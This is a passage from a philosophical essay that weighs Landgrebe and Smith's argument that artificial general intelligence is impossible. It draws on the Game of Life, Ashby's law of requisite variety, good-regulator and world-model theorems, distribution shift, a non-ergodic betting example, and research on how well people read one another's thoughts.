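A computer is not part of the system it models, but that fact cannot support the conclusion. A computer that calculates the orbits of the planets plays no relevant part in the solar system's gravity, yet Landgrebe and Smith count such calculations among the best models there are. The conclusion must therefore rest on the claim that a combination of simple operations can only model a logic system.

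Simon thinks this claim confuses two senses of "model". A model can be a mock-up, which represents a thing by resembling it, as an architect's cardboard house represents a real one. In this sense everything is a perfect model of itself, so a process inside a computer is a perfect model of a process inside a computer, and therefore of a logic system. Simon calls such models "Lagadonian", a term he associates with the philosopher David Lewis. It recalls the sages of Lagado in *Gulliver's Travels*, who carry objects and hold them up in place of words. But a model can also be mathematical, and then it need not resemble what it describes. A tide table describes the tides, although it is only ink on paper. The same process in a computer can be a mock-up of itself and a mathematical model of a storm.

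A pocket calculator is a logic system, yet it can calculate a chaotic process. One such process starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats these steps with each new result. Starting with 0.2 gives about 0.15 after ten rounds, while starting with 0.2001 gives about 0.25. The initial difference of 0.0001 has grown a thousandfold, and this sensitivity to small differences is what chaos means. The calculator itself remains predictable, but the process it is calculating has one of the seven properties of complex systems. One therefore cannot infer the properties of what a program represents from the properties of the thing it runs on, although this example does not show that a program could model a system with all seven properties.

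### The Game of Life

Simon also says that the argument on page 116 "proves too much", so both sides now make similar objections. His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. Two rules determine each step. A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and otherwise dies. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and otherwise stays dead.

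Three live squares in a row alternate forever between a horizontal and a vertical line. But one arrangement of five squares that fits in a three-by-three block throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable or repeating pattern. Nobody could tell this by looking at the five squares. As Simon says, the rule is simple, but one still has to run the program to find out what it will do. He thinks the game is complex enough to count against the claim that logic systems can only model logic systems.

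Simon adds that some philosophers and physicists hold that everything physical is computable. They may be wrong, he says, but it would be surprising if a single paragraph could refute them. He is objecting that the argument draws a very large conclusion from very little. This is a weaker objection than Gaunilo's against Anselm, since nobody knows that everything physical is computable.

He then considers whether Landgrebe and Smith could rescue the argument by requiring an adequate and synoptic model to give its predictions without a complete run of the simulation. The Game of Life may well then have no such model. But the Game of Life is a program, so if it counts as a complex system, some complex systems are programs. Landgrebe and Smith can then no longer say that a computer is the wrong kind of thing to be or to run a complex system.

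Landgrebe and Smith answer that the output of such programs only mimics some aspects of what complex systems produce. They compare it with Penrose tiling, in which a few shapes of tile, laid by simple rules, cover a floor in a pattern that never repeats regularly. They add that ChatGPT's output resembles that of a human mind to some extent, but that this does not make ChatGPT a complex system.

They are right about that, and they also have a good case that the Game of Life alone is a poor example of a complex system. Its grid, its two kinds of square and its rules never change, it needs no energy in the relevant sense, and it has no surroundings. If complexity requires all seven properties, as it does in Simon's own version of the argument, the game is not complex.

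The reply does not rescue the argument on page 116. By Landgrebe and Smith's definition, a model is adequate if it meets certain requirements. It does not have to be a complex system itself, just as an adequate model of a bridge does not have to carry traffic. They define AGI by whether the machine copes, so whether it is a complex system matters only if no other kind of system could cope, which is the point in dispute. Their reason why resemblance is not enough is that nobody can use mathematics to build a model of a complex system. But this is the impossibility premise, which the argument on page 116 was supposed to prove.

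### Will and understanding

Landgrebe and Smith also point to particular things that living beings have and computers lack, including a will. Simon had suggested that computers might outdo people at tasks that involve seeking power. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nothing can seek power without a will, which they say chimpanzees have and computers never can. Their reason, given in the reply to Søgaard, is that will and consciousness are impossible to model mathematically. The claim about the will therefore applies the impossibility premise again and gives no separate reason to think that a machine without models would fail.

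Living things might still cope partly because they have a will. Someone engrossed in a book looks up when she smells burning because she has a stake in not being burnt, and nobody had to tell her in advance to watch for it. Jaeger (2023) defends a related view in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He compares living systems with algorithmic ones, finds three fundamental differences that bear on agency, and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so. If only a proper agent can tell what matters in a new situation, the human case would not carry over to machines. But the claim that coping requires proper agency needs its own evidence, because complexity does not establish it.

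Consciousness raises a similar question. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith follow the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer's operations have mental significance only for observers. A dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, and likewise a computer's states mean something only because observers give them meaning. If this is correct, a computer does not understand what it is doing, but coping is a matter of what gets done. A smoke alarm wakes the household whether or not it understands fire. A smoke alarm copes with only one thing, and perhaps nothing without understanding could cope with as many things as a person does, but Searle's argument doesn't address that possibility.

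Landgrebe and Smith give most weight to what they call *objectifying intelligence*, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They hold that only humans have it, whereas all animals have *primal* intelligence, the ability to adapt to new situations, to some extent. In their reply to Simon, they say that objectifying intelligence is "obviously" the capability of a complex system and not of a computer.

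Objectifying intelligence cannot explain how people manage without adequate models, because crows and dogs also manage without them and, on Landgrebe and Smith's view, have no such intelligence. It would at most explain why humans cope better. Simon also doubts that the items on the list belong to a single capability, and suggests that they may be several separate ones. If they are, a computer could be capable of some but not others, and each would need its own argument instead of the word "obviously".

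### Direct access to the world

Emanuele Martinelli suggests another difference in *Complexity and Particularity*, his contribution to the *Cosmos + Taxis* symposium on the book. Martinelli is a philosopher, and his author page at *Argumenta* lists Smith as one of the two supervisors of his doctoral work at the University of Zürich. According to Landgrebe and Smith, he holds that people have immediate access to the world, above all through perception, which gives them the flexibility to deal with complex and unpredictable surroundings, while an artificial agent has only "mediated access". Landgrebe and Smith agree with this but reject his suggestion that machines have intentions.

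Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, defends a similar position. He says a computer "is not in the world", so in principle it cannot tell an object from a representation of the object, or reality from appearance. He also uses an example from Landgrebe and Smith's book, the length of a pause in conversation. The right length differs between a memorial dinner and a cocktail party, and depends on how emotional the occasion is, the other person's social standing, and whether that person has just looked at their phone. Someone at the table takes all this in at once, while a computer has to receive it as data.

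The example shows that a system that gets only typed text is missing most of the information that matters, but cameras and microphones supply some of it. The claim must then be that information from a camera is mediated in a way that information from an eye is not. Landgrebe and Smith are committed to the view that seeing is a physical process, in which light strikes the retina and signals travel along nerves, so "immediate" can't mean that nothing comes between the guest and the dinner. Perhaps it means that people do not first build an inner model and then consult it. In that case, direct access is just coping without a model, and one still has to ask why a machine with sensors could not do the same.

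Martinelli's comparison raises a further difficulty. He says that collective agents such as clubs, nations and armies also have only mediated access to the world. An army, for example, sees only through its soldiers' reports. Yet some armies operate rather well in very complex surroundings, so mediated access does not prevent an agent from coping. A defender will answer that the soldiers have direct access and that the army's flexibility comes from them. This may be true, but it leaves open what a soldier's eyes give him that instruments could not.

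### What Landgrebe and Smith concede about physics

In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith considered an argument from physics that would remove the difference in kind between brains and computers. David Deutsch had proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers could not do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer, which could. If the brain is a finite physical system and Deutsch is right, a universal quantum computer could simulate it.

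Landgrebe and Smith make three replies. The first is that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. The second is that simulating a brain would require knowing the equations that govern it and its exact starting state, which means specifying roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them. Nobody has such a description or any way to get one. The third is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events in a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

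They say they are strict materialists and have never suggested that intelligence involves anything non-physical. They call their view "nomological monism". This fits the book, which holds that four physical forces govern every interaction of matter, including those that make up conscious human beings. They also say they are claiming that nobody can get a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, not that its dynamics are "uncomputable once known".

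In the next paragraph of the paper, though, Landgrebe and Smith write that processes which nobody can model mathematically "are not computable". This does not follow in the usual sense of the word, in which a thing is computable if there is a program that produces it, whether or not anyone can find the program. There is certainly a short program that prints next Saturday's winning lottery numbers, since a program can print any numbers, but on Friday nobody knows which program it is. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean that nobody can compute what nobody can model, which is reasonable, but it is a statement about what people can find out.

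The position Landgrebe and Smith take in 2026 is a considerable retreat from their book. There they said that the impossibility was purely mathematical and did not come from any shortcoming in data, hardware, software or human brains. In 2026 the obstacle is missing data about 10²⁶ particles and the limits of the mathematics that human minds can create. They had already said in their reply to the critics that these limits are almost certainly biological, which would make them a shortcoming of human brains.

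### Which difference would block the objection

If people cope by means of something non-physical, we can't infer anything about machines, which are entirely physical, from the fact that people cope. This reply would block the objection completely, but Landgrebe and Smith can't use it because they are materialists. Van den Hauwe, who writes on the economics of entrepreneurship and shares their conclusion, also says that reaching it doesn't require rejecting scientific materialism.

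A materialist can instead coherently hold that coping is a physical process that no program could reproduce. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, whose work Simon cites, proved in 1981 that the wave equation has a solution that no computer can calculate, even though a computer can calculate the wave's starting state. So a process can obey a simple physical law and still be uncomputable. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight exceeds what any program can do, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Simon notes that even if Penrose is right about mathematics, coping with weather and people might still be computable.

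The reply would work if coping were uncomputable, because people would then do something that no logic system could do, and the physics of brains would explain why. But Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that coping is uncomputable. To claim it, they would have to show that uncomputable processes occur in brains and that people need them to cope. Neither follows from the seven properties, as the calculation with 0.2 and 0.2001 shows for chaos.

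The remaining view, and the closest to what they wrote in 2026, is that some program might reproduce what a brain does, but nobody can obtain it. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain. Fjelland repeats their observation that nobody can model even the most primitive organism, a single-celled archaeon, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it. If biologists cannot model an archaeon, they are much further from modeling a human brain.

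However, this view implies that being a logic system would not prevent a machine from coping, so the difference in kind no longer answers the objection. If a brain's dynamics would be computable once known, then a computer with the right program would respond to new situations as aptly as the brain does. It would do so while still being a logic system, with a fixed set of states and access to the world only through its sensors. The obstacle would be the builders' ignorance of the program. Whether they could find a suitable program without first describing a brain depends on the engineering premise.

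The proves-too-much objection applies to Landgrebe and Smith's last reply to Deutsch just as it applied to the original argument. They say that a simulated brain would inherit the problem of forecasting an open environment, but a real brain has the same problem. Every person's life is a single course of events in a non-ergodic world, and nobody has a predictive model of the environment they live in. If a simulated brain could not cope for that reason, neither could the brain it simulates.

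### What the critic still owes

Landgrebe and Smith take no position on whether the brain's dynamics are computable, and they reject Deutsch's principle as unproved. They can therefore leave open whether the brain is uncomputable or is computable by a program nobody can obtain, and they can fairly ask the critic to rule out the first possibility. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who argued that a computer could do whatever people do was assuming something like Deutsch's principle without stating it, since the conclusion does not follow from the fact that people are physical.

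They can also say that an obstacle to knowledge may hold in principle without being mysterious. *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* argues that, even if everything is physical, mathematical complexity can under certain conditions make it impossible in principle to explain the regularities of biology through chemistry and particle physics. If a similar barrier stands between physics and psychology, no amount of data would let anyone derive a brain's behaviour from its particles. The barrier would not stop anyone from working with the regularities of psychology itself, just as biologists do biology without deriving it from physics.

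A program might also exist, and be known, but take too long to run. Simon thinks that finding or using adequate models of complex systems would often be hopeless for this reason. Suppose a host wants the best possible order for 25 guests along one side of a table. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need nearly 500 million years to check them all. Landgrebe and Smith say that their argument is not about computing speed, but this may be a reasonable place for a defender to look for a difference between brains and computers. She would have to argue that brains quickly get, by physical means, results that a computer could get only by an impossibly long calculation. The seating plan shows how hard this would be to establish. The host does not find the best order either, but keeps quarrelling cousins apart and seats a deaf uncle near the speaker, and a short program could follow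 the same two rules.

The objection in steps O1 to O6 does not depend on any of this, because it concludes only that coping does not in general require an adequate and synoptic model. A critic who wants the stronger conclusion that a machine could do whatever people do also needs either Deutsch's principle, together with some reason to think the simulation would run fast enough, or machines that demonstrably cope.

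## What mathematics says about controlling a system without a complete model

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, engineers and AI researchers have proved several theorems about what it takes to control a system or to do well in varied surroundings. These theorems address something close to O2, the premise that nothing can cope with a complex system unless it has an adequate and synoptic model of it. They apply to anything that fits their definitions, including a thermostat, a cow or a computer. So if a theorem of this kind showed that no machine could cope with a complex system, it would also show that no animal could.

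### How many responses a controller needs

The simplest of these results comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes control as a two-player game played on a table of letters. The first player, who represents the disturbances, chooses a row. The second, the regulator, sees the row and chooses a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome. If no letter appears twice in the same column, a regulator who always chooses the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance. Ashby proves that in such a table, with *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r* divided by *c*.

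For example, a turntable on a restaurant table has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. A guest turns it forward from 0 by zero to seven places, and the host wants it back at 0. She can see how far he turned it, but she can turn it back by only zero to three places. If he turned it by three places or fewer, she can return it to 0. If he turned it further, she can always get it to 4. With four responses to eight possible disturbances, she can therefore limit the outcomes to two.

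She could not get the number of final positions down to one. For each of her four responses, only one of the guest's eight turns leaves the dishes at 0. So at most four of his turns can end there, and the rest must end somewhere else. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety".

The host needs enough responses, and she needs to see what the guest has done. She doesn't need to know why he turned the table or predict what he will do next. The law sets a minimum for responses and information without requiring a predictive model.

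The minimum also drops if the host tolerates small errors. Suppose each dish takes up two positions, so that being one place out doesn't matter, and her four responses are to turn the table back by zero, two, four or six places. She can now get the right dish in front of her every time. Ashby's formula for such cases also divides by the number of disturbances that a single response can deal with. Here that number is two, so the minimum is 8 / (4 × 2) = 1. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, treats passive protection, or buffering, in the same way. For example, thick fur reduces the number of different responses an animal needs to changes in the weather.

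Two of Ashby's exercises illustrate the quantities involved. In one, an insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each of which can carry 20 bits a second, for a total of 2,000. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in any second, so keeping track of them takes only ten bits a second. In the other, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He would need ten million bits a day to counter everything the enemy might do, but his signallers can send him only 576,000. He therefore cannot have complete control of the battle, but he may still win it, since winning doesn't require countering every manoeuvre.

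Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is only "a limited tautology" and that many phenomena contradict it if it is taken as a truth about the world. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law does not depend on experiment, because it is about how letters can be arranged in a table, and that no new device could overthrow it. In that respect it is the kind of impossibility that Landgrebe and Smith claim for AGI. If they used the law to argue that a computer's fixed number of states cannot match the endless disturbances of a complex environment, the same argument would apply to people, who have a limited number of nerves and muscles. The law would rule out complete control for both, without implying which copes better.

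### The good regulator theorem

A later theorem seems much closer to O2. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who wants to control a system well must make a model of it. They concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. If they had meant adequate and synoptic models, their theorem and the impossibility premise would together imply that no brain regulates anything complex both successfully and efficiently.

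They proved something more modest. They measure a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same outcome happens nearly every time and high when the outcomes are spread evenly. A regulator is optimal if no other could make the entropy lower. Suppose an optimal regulator responds in two different ways to the same state of the system. Both responses must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise the regulator could lower the entropy by using one of them more often. It can therefore drop one response without raising the entropy, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each state of the system.

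Conant and Ashby call this pairing of states with responses a model. For the turntable, the model is the host's rule. She turns it back as far as the guest turned it, or four places less if he turned it more than three. The rule describes her response to each position, but nobody could use it to predict what the guest will do.

Even this holds only for the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators may be just as good without being models, though they consider those "unnecessarily complex". They assume that the frequencies of the system's states are constant or change slowly. They also don't address regulators that are good but not optimal, such as people dealing with weather, markets and one another.

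The stronger reading has persisted anyway. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which argues against machine consciousness, accepts that a regulator needs an internal model and counts a thermostat as having a model of room temperature. If so, a model can be very small. The thermostat has no model of the weather outside or of the people who open the windows, though both change the room's temperature.

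Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in its title, and they replace it with a theorem that covers every good regulator. Their regulator is an agent that has internal states, receives signals from its sensors and acts on its environment. An observer decides which situations count as good, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which it and its environment will stay in good situations forever.

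Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. The observer matches each of the agent's internal states with a set of conditions the environment might be in. A thermostat that has switched the heating on might "believe" that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The match counts as an interpretation only if these beliefs change as a reasonable person's would when new signals come in, and if the agent, given its beliefs, always expects to remain in a good situation.

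Virgo and colleagues stress that the model may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state. Under the theorem, an observer can credit it with the belief that all is well with the door, a belief it never has to revise. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as she questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Most animals and machines fall between the two.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get O2 from the theorem, because no single sense of "model" supports both O1 and O2. If a model can be as minimal as the one a doorstop has of its surroundings, then everything that copes has a model, but it is false that no complex system can be modelled. The impossibility premise is plausible only if a model has to be good enough to build or emulate the system, and the theorem doesn't imply that a regulator needs a model that good.

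The theorem is also relevant to dynamical coupling, which, on Simon's reading, Landgrebe and Smith think people use instead of modelling. Virgo and colleagues start from a purely dynamical description, in which agent and environment change each other's states, and derive the beliefs from it. They conclude that models and coupling "appear to be two sides of the same coin". Their proof is for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so it may not carry over to brains. But it shows that a system can cope through coupling and still have a model, in the sense that doorstops and detectives have one.

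### What agents must learn to do well under many changes

The theorems so far are about keeping a system steady. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2024) examines what an agent must have learned to still do well after its surroundings change. That ability is closer to what AGI requires, and the paper's result is more favourable to O2.

In their setting, the agent makes one decision based on what it can observe, and the payoff depends on the decision and the surroundings. The decision doesn't change the surroundings, much as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The surroundings are a fixed set of variables, some of which cause others. A *distribution shift* is generally a difference between the situations a learner was trained on and those it later meets. Here it means an outside intervention on one or more of the variables. The agent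 is told which shift has happened and must then decide well without further practice. Its *regret* is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions are enough to work out a complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. This is true of almost all such problems, except those where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly. If the agent has a little regret, one can still work out an approximate model, though it may lack weak causal links. When the regret is small, the possible error in the model grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with little regret.

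Decisions can reveal the model behind them. Suppose a gardener covers her plants whenever the chance of frost is above 50 per cent, and a machine produces frost with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of frost is *p*, the total chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If she covers her plants whenever *q* is above 0.375, she is acting as if *p* were 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5, though she may never have estimated *p*. The proof recovers the whole causal model in much the same way, using combinations of interventions.

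Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to judge their risks well she must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. This seems right, but she needs to know only the causes that matter to her decisions. No doctor has an adequate and synoptic model of the human body, if that means one from which an engineer could build a body.

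### How accurate the model has to be

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues extended the approach to agents that act over many steps. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may be able to meet its goal either by carrying out a series of repairs or by fetching an engineer. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. With a δ of 0.1, it achieves every goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would.

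By a *world model* Richens and colleagues mean a set of estimates of these probabilities. They prove that one can recover such estimates from the agent's choices alone. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A lever that opens a gate with unknown probability illustrates the proof. The agent's first move commits it to having the gate open either at most three times in ten pulls or more than three times. A capable agent will usually choose the likelier outcome. An observer can estimate the probability by varying the number three and noting where the agent's choice switches. Longer series of pulls give finer estimates, which is why accuracy improves with *n*.

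For an action that works half the time, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | no useful limit |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent with long-term goals therefore needs quite an accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent. Its estimates for rare events, however, can be far off relative to the true probability. If something happens once in a thousand times, the limit on the error allows an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of 101 steps to overestimate the probability by up to 0.0047, almost five times its true value. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing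 about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. The link between competence and models seems to extend somewhat beyond the cases the theorem covers.

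Three papers from 2026 change the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, and needs them to be good at fewer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the same kind of environment, an agent that is not optimal and acts only on its current state cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level over all goals, however long. Small weaknesses compound over repeated steps, so an agent that is 1 per cent worse than the best at a step it must repeat 500 times will succeed less than 1 per cent as often.

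Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They show that an agent must estimate a transition accurately to perform well on goals that depend on it, but its model of everything else may be completely wrong. Someone shopping online needs to know what the checkout button does but not how the warehouse works. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that must find out which environment they are in. A nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish environments that call for different actions in the same situation, such as countries that drive on opposite sides of the road, but it need not distinguish environments where the same actions are right.

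### Whether these theorems support the impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith could draw on these results to argue that a machine with general, long-term competence must have an accurate model of its world, and that nobody can have an accurate model of a complex world. Richens and colleagues come close to saying this. They write that the openness, complexity and unpredictability of real systems limit how well anyone can model them, and that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

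But they apply this to any agent, "natural or artificial". If people meet the theorem's standard of competence, they have accurate enough models of their surroundings, so such models are possible. If people don't meet it, a machine doesn't have to either, since AGI is defined as coping about as well as people do. The second is more plausible for most of life, since few people can carry out hundred-step plans nearly as often as the best possible planner could.

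The theorems also require less than the word *model* suggests. A model that gives a coin a half chance of landing heads is accurate, though nobody can use it to predict the next toss. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible one, so an agent isn't penalised for failing to do what no agent could do. *Accurate* here means having roughly the right probabilities for the next step, at least where they affect what the agent should do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the models AI researchers now build, which only have to capture properties relevant to their purpose.

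A defender can fairly object that the 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a fixed list of states and probabilities that never change, whereas complex systems, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, change and acquire new elements. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to them. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be even tighter in more realistic settings. That may be true, but the tighter limits would apply to people as well.

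### The argument from distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith have a mathematical argument of their own, which they take from the theory of machine learning. A learner ends up with a rule *f* that gives a response *f*(*x*) to each situation *x*. If the right response would have been *y*, the loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) measures how bad the mistake is. The average loss on *n* training examples is

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

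What matters later is the expected loss on new cases,

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)],

where the cases come from some probability distribution. With enough examples, the first number is a good guide to the second as long as the training examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. Call the distribution in training D₀ and the one in use D₁. Landgrebe and Smith say that in a non-ergodic world the two will differ, which they write as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀. A small training loss then gives "no guarantee as to future performance". They hold that this is always so for human intelligence and its environment, because both are complex and non-ergodic, and that nobody can therefore collect an adequate sample of human behaviour.

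They make two related points about the universal approximation theorem, according to which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. They correctly note that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AGI is possible, but neither point shows that AGI is impossible. The case for impossibility rests on the argument from distribution shift.

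The first step of that argument assumes that non-ergodic behaviour and distribution shift go together. They often do, but either can occur without the other. In the gamble that Landgrebe and Smith borrow from Peters, a player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the odds are the same in every round, so a learner who had watched a thousand rounds would face no shift in the odds when she started to play. Conversely, someone who has learned about the weather only in January will face a large shift in July, although the seasons follow a regular cycle.

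The more serious difficulty is that the formulas aren't specific to machines. A crow that grows up in a wood and moves to a town must also use habits under D₁ that it formed under D₀, and so must a child on her first day at school. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that brains don't learn by minimising an average loss, but the guarantee is missing whenever the future differs from the past, however the learner arrived at *f*. The same applies to whatever the crow inherited rather than learned, since evolution shaped it under past conditions. David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century when he argued that experience can never prove that the future will resemble the past. Children and crows still learn from experience, and mostly benefit from it.

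The lack of a guarantee of success also doesn't imply failure. The formula D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀ doesn't rule out every guarantee, because it doesn't specify the size of the shift. Suppose a learner gets 2 per cent of familiar cases wrong, and after the shift one case in twenty is of a new kind. Even if the learner gets every new case wrong, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 5, or 6.9 per cent.

Two points support the argument here. In a changing world, nobody knows beforehand how large the shift will be, and the rare new case may be the one that matters most, such as a child running into the road while a flock of birds flies past. These are good reasons to be careful with self-driving cars. Insurers charge new drivers more for the same reasons, but nobody concludes that new drivers will never learn to drive.

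Richens and Everitt's converse theorem goes further by showing that a learner can have a guarantee under shift. An agent with an approximately correct causal model can make nearly optimal decisions after many different interventions, including ones it has never met. The guarantee doesn't extend to shifts that introduce new variables, which Richens and Everitt say their approach doesn't naturally cover. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that they mean shifts of this kind, because complex systems keep acquiring new variables. But they would still need to show that machines must fail when this happens, and no theorem guarantees that people will succeed.

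### Coping with a non-ergodic gamble

Landgrebe and Smith's gamble is a good test of whether non-ergodic behaviour prevents coping. Each round multiplies the amount staked by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05 a round, but a player who stakes everything each time has a long-run factor of about 0.949 a round, the square root of 1.5 × 0.6.

She can instead stake only a fraction *f* of her wealth and keep the rest. A win then multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5*f* and a loss by 1 − 0.4*f*, so her long-run factor is √((1 + 0.5*f*)(1 − 0.4*f*)). With a quarter of her wealth at stake, this is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006. The table shows what 100 pounds becomes after 50 wins and 50 losses, in any order.

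| Share of wealth staked each round | Long-run factor per round | 100 pounds becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.004 | 149 |
| 25% | 1.006 | 186 |
| 40% | 1.004 | 149 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.981 | 15 |
| 100% | 0.949 | about 0.50 |

Any stake under half of her money makes it grow in the long run. She cannot predict a single round, and her wealth is still non-ergodic, since the average over many players differs from what happens to her. But a rough rule such as "never stake more than a third" is enough, and it still works if the odds change slightly. If she stakes a quarter, for example, her money still grows when her chance of winning drops to 48 per cent.

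Landgrebe and Smith foresee an appeal to the gamble's simplicity. They reply that being able to calculate its averages doesn't mean one can treat non-ergodic phenomena in general as regular, and that "the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems". They are right that the gamble is a very easy case. The player faces two possible results with known odds, and working out that half is the limit requires knowing those odds. Nobody knows the odds of a friendship or a war, and those odds soon change.

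The gamble still refutes the general claim that nothing can cope with a non-ergodic process without predicting it. If real complex systems are harder to cope with, the reason must be some other feature, such as unknown odds or new kinds of event, and anyone making the argument then has to show that this feature defeats machines. In a less artificial example, Landgrebe and Smith say that the particles in an ideal bottle of water behave ergodically at rest and non-ergodically when the bottle is heated or shaken. In that case, anyone who boils water for tea is coping with a non-ergodic process, and so is a kettle that switches itself off. Both can do so because making tea depends on the temperature of the water and not on the path of each particle. Holding a conversation is far more difficult, but that difficulty does not follow from non-ergodic behaviour alone.

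## Studies of how well people understand and predict one another

Step O5 of the objection is that people cope with one another. Nobody seriously doubts this, but Simon's dilemma depends on how well they cope. Researchers have measured this and found that people are poor at inferring what others think and feel, and worse at predicting how someone's life will go. They cope largely because they can ask, listen and correct themselves.

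### Guessing what someone is thinking

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, devised a widely used test of *empathic accuracy*, the ability to tell what another person is thinking or feeling from moment to moment. In the test, which he described in an interview with Bye (2011), a camera records two people talking. Each then watches the recording in a separate room, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. They then watch it again, and wherever the other person reported a thought or feeling, the tape stops and they guess what it was.

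Independent judges compare the guesses with the reports. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, which follows Ickes's scoring, a guess earns two points if its content is essentially the same as the report's, one if it is similar and none if it is different. The score is the percentage of available points earned. Someone who guesses two thoughts out of ten correctly and the other eight wrong scores 20 per cent.

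That is about the average for two strangers, Ickes told Bye. Close friends average about 30 per cent, and married couples do as well or slightly better. Scores seem to have a ceiling of around 60 per cent. People who rely only on the conversation's general theme and stereotypes about the other person score about 5 per cent. The men in the couples study averaged 20.33 per cent when guessing their partners' thoughts, no better than Ickes's strangers. But scores from different studies are hard to compare, because some people's thoughts are easier to guess than others'.

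People infer much of what others are thinking from their words. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who also saw it. People who saw the picture but couldn't make out the words did much worse, and even a transcript alone was more useful than the picture alone. In Hodges and Kezer's own experiment, 326 White American students guessed the thoughts of nine Middle Eastern men in filmed interviews. The students did better when their guesses stayed close to what the men were saying aloud. They also did better when their guesses were more stereotypical, which Hodges and Kezer had not expected.

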